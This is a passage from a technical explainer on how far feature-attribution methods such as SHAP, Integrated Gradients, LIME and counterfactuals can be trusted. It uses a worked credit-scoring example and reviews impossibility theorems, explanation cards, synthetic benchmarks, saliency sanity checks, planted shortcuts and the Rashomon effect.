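This formula depends only on the term's value at the applicant's income and at the baseline's income. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Here the question is whether a raise of 20 thousand would increase the score. The applicant needs some rule that turns the attributions into a yes or a no, and the rule may involve chance. Its sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when the raise would help, taken at whichever such model makes that probability lowest. Its specificity is the probability that it answers no when the raise would not help, again at the least favourable model. The theorem is

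specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof uses two models like those of lenders A and B. Their attributions are identical, so any rule based on them answers yes with the same probability p for both. Yes is correct for lender B and wrong for lender A, so the rule's sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p. Someone who ignores the explanation and answers yes with probability p for every model reaches the same bound. The natural rule, "a positive attribution means that more income helps", always answers yes here, which is right for lender B and wrong for the other two lenders.

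Bilodeau and colleagues need two assumptions to find such a pair in general. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave one way near the case and another way further off, a condition neural networks easily meet. Second, some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user asks about, because the second model makes up the difference there. If the applicant had asked what would happen at the baseline's own income of 40 thousand, the attribution would have correctly shown the score falling by 10 points for all three lenders.

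The result covers several uses of attributions, including recourse (finding out what to change to get a different decision) and the search for shortcuts.

### Linear models and tiny changes

The theorem does not apply to linear models. If the applicant knows that the score changes linearly with income, then +10 points for an extra 40 thousand of income means 0.25 points per thousand, and only lender B's formula fits.

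This exception covers only what the model computes, not who repays. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises proofs that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Some of the proofs use linear models. Suppose recorded income includes bonuses that have nothing to do with repayment, and a second column records the bonuses. A good linear model subtracts the second column from the first, so the bonus column gets a negative attribution. This is correct about the model, because the column does affect the score, but a loan officer would be wrong to conclude that people with bonuses tend to default.

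Very small changes are another exception, if the user looks at the gradient. At an income of 80 thousand, the gradient is 0 for lender A, 0.25 for lender B and −0.5 for lender C, so it distinguishes the three models, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot do. The theorem does not cover gradients because they do not add up to the prediction. How small the change has to be depends on the model. At lender A, someone who earns 59.9 thousand has a gradient of 0.5, but the score stops rising at 60 thousand.

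The theorem shows that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing on the least favourable model in the class. It does not show how often this happens with the models that banks train.

### Running the model on the question itself

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question, then running the model many times on inputs relevant to it. They found that this can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods.

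Two runs of lender A's model are enough to answer the applicant's question. The model scores the applicant 15 at incomes of 90 and 100 thousand, the same as at 80 thousand. SHAP software runs the model many times, but on mixtures of the applicant's values and the baseline's. In the example, it tries only incomes of 40 and 80 thousand, so it collects no evidence about the effect of a raise.

Two runs prove nothing about an income of 95 thousand unless there is a limit on how fast the score can change, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. If the score never changes by more than 0.5 points per thousand of income, it can reach at most 17.5 between the runs, which is still a refusal, because no income in that range is more than 5 thousand away from a tested one. If the limit were 1 point per thousand, the score could reach 20, and the lender would need more runs.

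Running most credit models once takes little time, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Testing ten values takes 10 runs for one feature, 1,000 for three features and 10^20 for twenty. A lender can therefore check how a raise would affect the model's result, but can't check every combination of changes in an applicant's life.

The approach also depends on someone knowing what to test. Without the explanation in the LIME experiment, nobody would have thought to test whether the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which the training data then confirmed. Attributions seem better suited to suggesting what to test than to settling the answer. Repeated queries also require access to the model, which a refused applicant does not normally have.

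### When an explanation rules anything out

Bilodeau and colleagues fix a question and show that certain methods cannot answer it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a paper first posted in 2025, ask whether an explanation supports any new conclusion at all about how the model treats other cases. They follow what a reader knows, step by step:

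1. The reader starts with some background knowledge, such as "the model is a decision tree". The class F contains every function that fits it.
2. The reader learns the applicant's score. Only the functions in F that produce this score remain possible.
3. The reader learns the explanation. Only the functions that also produce this explanation remain.
4. Now draw a random sample of other customers. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, the functions left after step 2 could give these customers some set of scores that none of the functions left after step 3 could.

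An "explanation" that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful, but it rules out nothing. The gradient of a decision tree is a subtler example. A tree's output is constant between its splits, so the gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient does rule out trees that split exactly at the applicant's income. But a tree that splits a cent higher would score every customer in the sample the same way, so the reader has learned nothing useful.

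This test is easy to pass, because an explanation only has to restrict the model's behaviour in a tiny region around the applicant, as long as another customer could fall into that region. Günther and colleagues prove that the common methods nevertheless fail it when the class F is rich. Their table of results, in simplified form, also covers anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "one late payment and another open loan", given together with the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

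| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with limited steepness | a limit on the steepness and on how fast the gradient changes |
| SHAP (interventional) | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor that holds for only some of the matching cases | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
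| Counterfactual that need not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a limit on the tree's depth, or the score at the counterfactual and a limit on how fast scores change |

The proofs all start with any function that gives the sampled customers the desired scores, then alter it where there are no sampled customers until it produces the required explanation. For a gradient, a small bend at the applicant's values is enough. Even a linear function can be given any gradient at a point by adding invisibly small wiggles. SHAP is harder to dismiss because its values depend on much more of the model. But apart from the model's average output, they depend only on cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If every feature varies continuously, a random sample contains no such customers.

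The theorem assumes continuously distributed features, but in real credit data late payments come in whole numbers and many customers have exactly one, so the theorem does not directly cover the example score. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant within the cells of a fixed grid, which suggests that coarse features help. But that result can fail when features are perfectly correlated, as a customer's monthly and annual income are. Interventional SHAP values then depend on the model's output for hypothetical people whose two incomes contradict each other, which gives no information about real customers.

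Counterfactuals are more informative if they are truly the nearest, because the reader then knows that every closer case in the surrounding region is also refused. In practice, software finds counterfactuals by heuristic search, which cannot guarantee that no closer one exists. Without that guarantee, the reader knows the decision for only one additional point. Knowing the score at that point can help show whether nearby cases get the same decision. Closing the other loan gives the applicant 20 points, two more than needed, so if the score changes by at most 0.5 points per thousand of income, the applicant would still be approved if their income rose or fell by up to 4 thousand.

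Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them does not solve the problem. People often do collect many, averaging SHAP values over many cases to understand a model as a whole. The definition Günther and colleagues use counts only functions that an explanation excludes with certainty. A thousand consistent explanations might still make strange functions improbable, a question they leave to future research. They still see a use for explanations in exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. For high-stakes decisions, they want the provider to add information about how simple the model is.

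### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for that information. It starts with how people use explanations. For example, a 32-year-old applicant is told that she needs 14,000 dollars in her account instead of 4,000, so she plans to save 5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that slightly more than 14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but the counterfactual guarantees neither.

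The lender states on an explanation card which of these assumptions are true. The loan card in the paper comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data, with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM). The lender has refused an applicant who has no savings, and advises them to open a savings account and save 100 DM. The card also includes three kinds of guarantee.

| Statement on the card | Property | What must be true of the model |
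| --- | --- | --- |
| The advice also holds for savings above 100 DM. | Monotonicity | A further increase in savings never reverses the approval. |
| It holds as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference. | Stability of the counterfactual | Every case in a box around the counterfactual gets approval. |
| The same refusal and advice apply to similar applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM. | Stability around the input | Every case in a box around the applicant gets a refusal, and the same change leads to approval. |

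The card also cautions that a change in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.

The box in the second row is the region of stability. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a box, or the one in the third row, is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because it guarantees approval only for people who have more savings and are identical to the counterfactual in every other respect. If the other features vary continuously, no real applicant will match exactly, not even the original applicant two years later.

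We can do the same for the example score. The applicant's counterfactual is to close the other loan, which gives a score of 20. With one late payment and no other loan, the score is at least 18 for any income of 56 thousand or more. With a second late payment, it is at most 10. The lender could therefore write: "If you close your other loan, we will approve your application as long as you earn at least 56 thousand and have no more than one late payment." The counterfactual alone did not include the limit on late payments, and an applicant who emptied her account to repay the loan might have exceeded it.

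A card may also expose an implausible model. It is odd that opening a checking account could lead to a loan being refused, so a loan officer who read that condition would have good reason to ask what the tree had learned. Without the condition, the advice to save 100 DM looks sensible.

The provider has to do more work than for an ordinary explanation, but this is easy for a single decision tree. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "savings above 100 DM", that together define a box in which every case gets the same output. The software finds the path that the counterfactual follows and prints its conditions. To get the box around the applicant, it shifts the counterfactual's box back by the recommended change and keeps the part where the tree's current output is a refusal.

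A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, so it has no single decision path to show. Günther and colleagues trained a forest of 20 trees to predict whether people have a high income. The counterfactual recommended longer working hours, but working even longer than recommended reversed the favourable prediction. For such models, the provider can search for a region where an explanation holds by running the model. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that looks for the largest cube around a case within which an explanation remains good enough. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. Because a cube extends equally far in every direction, a single sensitive feature can make the whole region small.

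Cards for SHAP are more technical. Günther and colleagues use models that predict heart disease. Comparing the SHAP values of age for two patients does not necessarily show how a prediction would change with age, because the SHAP values of the other features can change too. For example, if age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and 0 for a 53-year-old, the model would not necessarily give the first patient a higher risk at 53. The card therefore shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and two dotted lines. To draw the lines, the software varies the age of each of these patients, records how the prediction changes, and keeps the largest and smallest results. If the lines are far apart, the doctor cannot use the SHAP values to judge the effect of age. The lines are exact only for these 50 patients, and another patient could fall outside them.

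A card describes one fixed model, so if the lender retrains its model or raises its threshold before the applicant returns, the guarantee lapses unless the lender has promised to honour it. It is also unclear whether people understand the cards. Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether cards reduce misinterpretation to future user studies.

### Worst cases and trained models

Günther and colleagues point out that an applicant cannot take for granted that a bank will avoid very strange functions, though they accept that a bank is unlikely to use one. This matters for the obvious objection to these proofs, that no bank would use lender C's model because a score that falls as income rises would fail an ordinary plausibility check before it reached a customer.

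I think it matters more that ruling out strange models often isn't enough.

Suppose the applicant knows that the score never falls as income rises. That rules out lender C, but lenders A and B remain. Both use ordinary formulas, yet a raise would secure the loan from only one of them.

The reply is stronger against the results on unlimited complexity. Every real decision tree has a limited depth, and SHAP is informative once the reader knows the limit. But the proof relies on samples with more cases than the tree can have end points. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 end points, and one of depth 30 can have more than a billion. For a deep tree, the explanation may meet the definition of informative and still be useless to the applicant.

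Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, respond to the complaint that the known counterexamples are artificial. One of their models has only two features, each 0 or 1. With their free parameter set to 1, it gives these outputs:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

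In the last row, with all four rows equally likely as the baseline, feature 1 gets a SHAP value of 0 and feature 2 gets 1. Yet changing feature 1 alone moves the output from 1 to 3, while changing feature 2 alone leaves it at 1. The zero is the average of +1 and −1, feature 1's contributions under the two orders in which the features can be added. It is a correct Shapley value, but it misleads anyone who reads it as "no effect". Létoffé and colleagues prove that similar failures occur in arbitrarily many classifiers with yes-or-no features, and in regression models that change smoothly and at a limited rate, so smoothness does not rule them out. The proof does not show how often training produces such a model.

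According to another theorem, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated and several models are equally good. The theorem needs only these conditions, which are common in practice.

The heart disease models are better evidence about ordinary training, because Günther and colleagues used standard software and real patient data. In a forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth, similar patients of nearly the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. A simpler model, with 100 trees of depth 3, produced a usable card for one patient. For another patient, the SHAP values rose with age among similar patients, although the model's prediction for that patient fell with age. These examples show that a provider cannot approve SHAP once for a whole model and then stop checking, but they were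 chosen to illustrate a problem and do not show how common it is.

In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) object that Bilodeau and colleagues test for behaviour in a neighbourhood, while a SHAP value describes a single point. They see interactions between features as the real limit of SHAP. They prove that conditional SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a class of models only if those models have no interactions, including those that arise when correlated features carry the same information.

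This is consistent with the example of the three lenders, whose income terms do not interact with anything, because the two results concern different amounts of evidence. The applicant has one SHAP value, which is one point on the income curve. A validator who plots the SHAP values of thousands of customers against their incomes would see the curve itself and could easily tell lender A from lender B, provided that the curve has no abrupt changes between the points.

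To find out whether interactions matter, Enouen and Liu suggest training a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, on the same data. If it easily matches the opaque model's accuracy, or reproduces its predictions, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset. Matching the predictions is the safer test, since two models can be equally accurate and still rely on different features. Additive models, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of features, often perform as well as any other model on tabular data such as a bank's. They do not perform as well on images, and Enouen and Liu found a large gap in a bird classification task. A lender whose additive model passes the test could also use it in place of the opaque model and show applicants its curves instead of SHAP values.

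## Experiments in which the true drivers are known

A lender with an opaque model cannot look up which features drove a refusal, so it has nothing to check an explanation against. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) cites a count of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods. One in three of those papers offered only anecdotes as evidence, and one in seven tested its method on users. For a stricter test, researchers set up cases in which they know the true drivers. They invent the rule that generates the data, write the model by hand, or plant a feature that the model is almost certain to learn. They then score the method's explanations against the known drivers.

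*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the outcome in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. These are the same only if the model has learned the rule behind the data. If it has learned something else, an explanation can correctly identify what influences the prediction without identifying what determines the outcome.

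### The Bank of England staff simulation

In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino tested four popular explanation methods on synthetic data. They work in the Bank of England's model review division and published the results on the Bank's staff blog, where posts express their writers' own views.

Cickovic and Serafino generated two data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, and a few were stronger, a pattern they consider typical of credit-risk and economic data. In both data sets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the weights, or coefficients, gave a true ranking of the features.

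On each data set, they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model (which also combines many trees) and a neural network. They ranked each model's features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, and compared the rankings with the true one for the top ten features. They did all this 500 times.

Their measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i, and there are n features without ties, it is

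ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If a method ranks ten features correctly except that it puts the most important one last, the other nine each move up one place, and ρ = 1 − 6 × 90/990, or about 0.45.

With independent features, every method scored close to 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, results varied much more from run to run, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no weight took its place. A bank usually has one data set, not 500, so it could not tell whether its result was one of the good ones.

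Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods become unreliable under realistic conditions and can obscure the true drivers of a model's behaviour. They suggest reporting importance for groups of related features and examining how a model's output changes under structured "what if" variations. They consider conditional SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use.

### Error in the model and error in the explanation

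The true ranking in this simulation describes how the data were generated, not the 4,000 models that Cickovic and Serafino fitted to them. A model can depart from the rule behind its data without predicting any worse. For example, data from the lender that records both monthly and annual income might follow the rule 0.5 × annual income. A model could instead learn 0.25 × annual income + 3 × monthly income, which gives the same result for every customer. A faithful explanation would report that the model uses both features, but scoring it against the original rule would mark it wrong about monthly income, which has zero weight in that rule.

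This problem does not arise when features are independent, because no feature can serve as a proxy for another. Agreement fell after Cickovic and Serafino introduced correlation between features. The fall could therefore come from the models, the explanations or both.

The linear regression helps to separate them. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance of feature j is

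2 β̂ⱼ² Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where β̂ⱼ is the fitted coefficient and x̄ⱼ the feature's average. The slope of the partial dependence curve is simply β̂ⱼ. An interventional SHAP value is β̂ⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) if the baseline is the whole data set. Correlations with other features appear in none of these expressions. If the features all have the same spread, the three methods rank them by the size of their fitted coefficients, however correlated they are.

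Correlation does make the fitted coefficients themselves less certain. The standard error of β̂ⱼ is

σ / (sⱼ √(n(1 − Rⱼ²)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, sⱼ that of the feature, n the number of rows, and Rⱼ² the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. With 50,000 rows, σ and sⱼ both equal to 1, and other features that predict as much as 90% of this one, the standard error is only 0.014. Errors of that size can swap two features whose weights nearly tie, but they can't push one of the top three out of the top ten unless many weights are almost equal.

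These three methods should therefore still agree almost perfectly with the true ranking when a linear regression is fitted accurately to features of equal spread. If agreement fell for linear regression too, the likely causes are very large noise, weights that are close together, unequal spreads or the software's settings. Cickovic and Serafino could check the first two by comparing the fitted coefficients with the true ones, a comparison their post does not report.

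Even if the inputs were uncorrelated, unequal spreads would make the coefficients the wrong measure of importance. In the example score, each late payment lowers the score by 10 points and each additional thousand of income raises it by 0.5, so ranking by coefficients puts late payments first. Suppose that among customers below the income cap, the standard deviation is 12 thousand for income and 0.3 for late payments. Income then typically shifts the score by 6 points and late payments by 3, so SHAP and permutation importance would correctly put income first.

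Correlation between features can make permutation importance rank them wrongly in flexible models. Hooker and Mentch generated an outcome from ten features, of which only the first two could be correlated, and repeated the simulation 50 times. With no correlation, linear models, random forests and neural networks all ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but permutation importance for forests and networks put the two correlated features above three others with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger.

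Hooker and Mentch attribute misleading importance scores to extrapolation. They trained random forests on data in which the outcome depended on only one feature, and a second, irrelevant feature was highly correlated with the first. The forests' predictions barely depended on the irrelevant feature in regions with data, but they did depend on it in regions without data. Shuffling a feature's values moves many cases into those empty regions. The importance score accurately measures how the forest treats such cases, but few readers of the score would be interested in them.

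In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, which had one correlated pair of features, weak correlation stopped mattering once the sample was large. This seems at odds with the result from Bank staff Cickovic and Serafino, but they had 50 features, many of them related.

The Bank staff's simulation is good evidence against reading a feature ranking as a list of what determines repayment. A validator can conclude much less from it about what a model uses, because the staff never compared an explanation with the model it explained.

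### Benchmarks with different right answers

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) compared explanations with the known contributions of each term in models that add up separate terms. In these models, each term's contribution to a prediction is known exactly. They object to earlier tests that scored LIME and SHAP against regression coefficients, because neither method's numbers are meant to equal those coefficients.

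On data sets about house prices, reoffending and credit (the last from the scoring company FICO), SHAP's error was at most 0.003, where 0 means that the contributions have exactly the right proportions. LIME's error ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. Features in real data are seldom independent, so SHAP's low error suggests that correlation alone does not make its explanations of additive models inaccurate. This accuracy is also expected mathematically, since for such models SHAP returns each term minus its average. In 2,000 invented models, every method's errors grew with the number of features and with the number and complexity of the interactions. Where several features interacted, Carmichael and Scheirer compared only the sum of their contributions, so they did not test how a method divides that sum among the features.

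In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) proposes a new attribution method and compares it with four established ones on three invented classification tasks. Each task has 20 features, 14 or 15 of which are noise. The method filters out directions in which the network's gradients are weak across the training data, then multiplies each feature's distance from its average by a gradient. In the table, the first number is the rank correlation with the true attributions and the second is the share of attribution given to noise features.

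| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56, 25% | 0.40, 45% | 0.43, 53% |
| Input × gradient | 0.52, 30% | 0.40, 46% | 0.43, 54% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |

On the task with interactions, even the best method gave 40% of the credit to features unrelated to the outcome. But the network may have used those features. Some of its training labels were randomly wrong, and it still matched every label, so it must have memorised some of the errors, perhaps using the unrelated features. Katakam scored only the test cases that the network classified correctly, because it may use other features when it is wrong. That helps, but a network can also use unrelated features when it classifies a case correctly. A method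 that filters out weak gradients will score better on this test even if it hides something the network does.

Katakam also tried the five methods on real data about incomes and credit card defaults. He replaced the features each method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. The methods scored almost the same, and the one that did best on the invented tasks came last on the income data. This test measures how well a method ranks features overall, not how well it explains single cases, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show that a lender can't use a method's score at one of these jobs to choose it for the other.

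Miró-Nicolau and colleagues derived the correct explanations from the trained model by altering its inputs and recording how much the output changed. For tabular data, they lowered one feature by a single small step. The plain gradient, which measures almost the same thing, scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the recorded changes, while SHAP scored 0.60 and LIME 0.56. For silhouettes of birds, they removed a wing or a beak. They had trained the network on incomplete birds so that the altered images would resemble its training data. No method scored above 0.38 on these images.

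On tabular data, then, each benchmark has a different winner. The example score shows why:

| Benchmark | Right answer for a feature | For the refused applicant's income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carmichael and Scheirer | its term in the model, compared here with the baseline case | +10 |
| Katakam | the gradient of the true formula times the distance from the baseline | 0 |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | the change in output after one small step down | 0 |

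SHAP's +10 is right in the first row and wrong in the other two, although the applicant, the model and the explanation are the same. Before relying on a benchmark, a lender would have to check that the benchmark's definition of importance matches the lender's own question.

### Text models that have learned nothing

Researchers can also know the right answer in advance by using data that contain no pattern. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (December 2025) trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels, so the models could do no better than chance. They then used six attribution methods to identify the most important item in each sequence. Across a thousand test sequences, an unbiased method applied to an unbiased model should pick every position about equally often.

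When applied to ModernBERT on sequences of commas and full stops, the plain gradient gave much more weight to the start of the text. Its distance from an even spread was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for Integrated Gradients and 0.07 for LIME. Attributions for ModernBERT generally depended less on position than those for BERT, and more on the particular word or punctuation mark.

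Kamp and colleagues argue that the methods must contribute to these preferences, since the methods disagree about the same model. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish which method is wrong. A network whose output hardly varies can still react slightly more to the first position than to the others, in which case a gradient method that ranks that position highest would be correct. When Kamp and colleagues ran two standard erasure tests on one of the data sets, all the scores were within 0.07 of zero, so the supposedly most important item had almost no effect.

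An attribution method always ranks something first, even when a model has learned nothing, so a reader can't tell from a highlighted word whether the model has learned anything. The preferences also appeared, more weakly, in models that had learned their task. Kamp and colleagues trained both models to recognise statements about causes, using texts with three such sentences in every possible order. The word ranked most important for BERT came from the last sentence somewhat more often than from the others.

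### Randomisation tests of saliency maps

The idea of explaining a model that has learned nothing useful is older in image recognition. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels.

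Plain gradients changed substantially, and so did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map for a trained network and a random one. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the values changed almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible after much of the network was random, so a person looking at the map might notice nothing wrong.

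*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results depend on the task. If a picture contains one object, maps for very different networks may all outline it. The researchers therefore built pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed these modified tests, as did the plain gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) largely agreed with the original tests, finding that methods that leave the gradients unmodified did react to random weights.

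A method that fails the test on a particular task cannot help find faults in what the network learned on that task. Passing is only weak evidence that a method works, since a method that returned different random noise for every network would also pass.

### Planted shortcuts

One of the main reasons for using explanations is to find shortcuts. In a well-known success, an explanation showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which Ribeiro and colleagues could see had nothing to do with religion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would also alert someone who did not know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

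Researchers planted a shortcut in a single class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class in which they had planted it. They classified models that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the shortcut, and models that switched less than 10% of the time as normal.

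When the images contained the tag, the maps highlighted it, but they also did so for normal models. For the dog photographs, the similarity between an Integrated Gradients map and a perfect outline of the tag was 0.79 if the model relied on the tag and 0.77 if it did not. The blurred background was also hard to detect with these methods, even for a tester who knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw a saliency map (SmoothGrad), some saw the most influential training images, and some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

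| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were both warned about possible shortcuts and shown TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, saliency maps and TCAV helped a little, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but a rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using a model.

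Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 140 of the models to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on the other 60. With Integrated Gradients maps, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on one set of pictures and at least 98% accurate on the other. It did better than chance even on pictures from unaffected classes that did not contain the shortcut, where a person would see nothing suspicious.

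They also criticised the similarity scores from the earlier study as hard to interpret, because maps of pure noise could score almost as well as ideal ones. Their own solution, the classifier, is hard to use in practice because it needs dozens of models that someone has already sorted by whether they have the shortcut. A hospital has only one model and does not know what the shortcut is.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in text classifiers by making the presence or order of certain made-up words determine the label. They checked that the models used these words by testing on new texts that contained the shortcut. Models trained with the shortcut were almost 100% accurate, while models trained without it were right half the time, no better than guessing.

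How well the attributions worked depended on details that few users would think about. A gradient gives hundreds of numbers per word, which the software has to combine into one. For BERT, 87% to 100% of the top-ranked words belonged to the shortcut when the software used the length of the vector, but only 34% to 46% did when it used the average of the numbers. For an older type of network, using the vector length often found just half of the shortcut words. Multiplying the gradient by the input found every one-word shortcut there, but as few as 35% of the words when the shortcut needed two.

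Two studies report better results. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests classifiers that combine images with text, and measures how much each contributes to a prediction. A mark planted as a shortcut in images of digits raised the image's average share from 40% to 75%. The method looks for cases with an unusual share, and it ranked a case with the shortcut above a normal one at least 98% of the time, though the test started from only 10 to 15 examples per group. The method works without knowledge of the shortcut, but it needs normal cases for comparison, and a shortcut present in nearly all of the data would not look unusual. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers with a shortcut in a growing share of the pictures. The importance that its method gave to real concepts fell along with the classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two data sets.

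### From planted shortcuts to real models

A planted shortcut is usually easy to learn and unrelated to the subject. The made-up words in the text experiments predicted the label perfectly, and the tagged X-ray models switched their answers at least 85% of the time. Real shortcuts can be weaker and harder to separate from legitimate evidence. For example, hospitals may use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to move, so a model that recognises the machine has also learned something about the patient, even though the machine is not a feature of the lungs. Researchers therefore can't mark the machine as simply a right or wrong feature for the model to use.

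If a method misses a shortcut that the model demonstrably uses, nobody should rely on it to find similar shortcuts in similar models. Success is harder to generalise, because results differed between one-word and two-word shortcuts and between two types of network. These experiments also assume an honest developer, but someone can deliberately build a model whose explanations mislead.

A lender could avoid some of the problem by running the experiment on its own data. It could copy its records, add an invented branch code that predicts repayment, train its usual type of model on the copy, and confirm that changing the code changes the score. If its explanation software then fails to rank the code near the top, the lender has learned that the software can miss a feature that its own type of model uses, which it could not have learned from a published benchmark. If the software succeeds, the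 lender still doesn't know whether the software would find a shortcut spread over twenty correlated features.

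## Comparisons of equally accurate models

Before a lender uses a credit model, its staff usually train several and compare them on customers whose repayment records they already know. The best few are often about equally accurate. The lender chooses one, and a refused applicant gets an explanation of that model's result. With another of the best models, the lender might have refused the same applicant because of different features, or approved the loan.

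### The Rashomon effect

Many models can fit the same data about equally well and still rely on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the 1950 film in which several people give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Suppose, in the example score, that every past customer with another open loan has exactly one late payment and all other past customers have none. The lender could then replace the penalties in the formula with a single 15-point penalty, for either the late payment or the loan, without changing any past customer's score.

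| Penalty in the formula | Attribution for late payments | Attribution for other loan | Applicant's score now | Score after closing the other loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per late payment, and 5 more if there is another loan | −12.5 | −2.5 | 15 | 20 |
| 15 per late payment | −15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 for another loan | 0 | −15 | 15 | 30 |

The three models are equally accurate on past customers, and all refuse the applicant. Each set of attributions is correct for its model, but closing the other loan leads to approval only under the formulas in the top and bottom rows. The lender can't tell from its records which formula is right, because every past customer with a late payment also had another loan.

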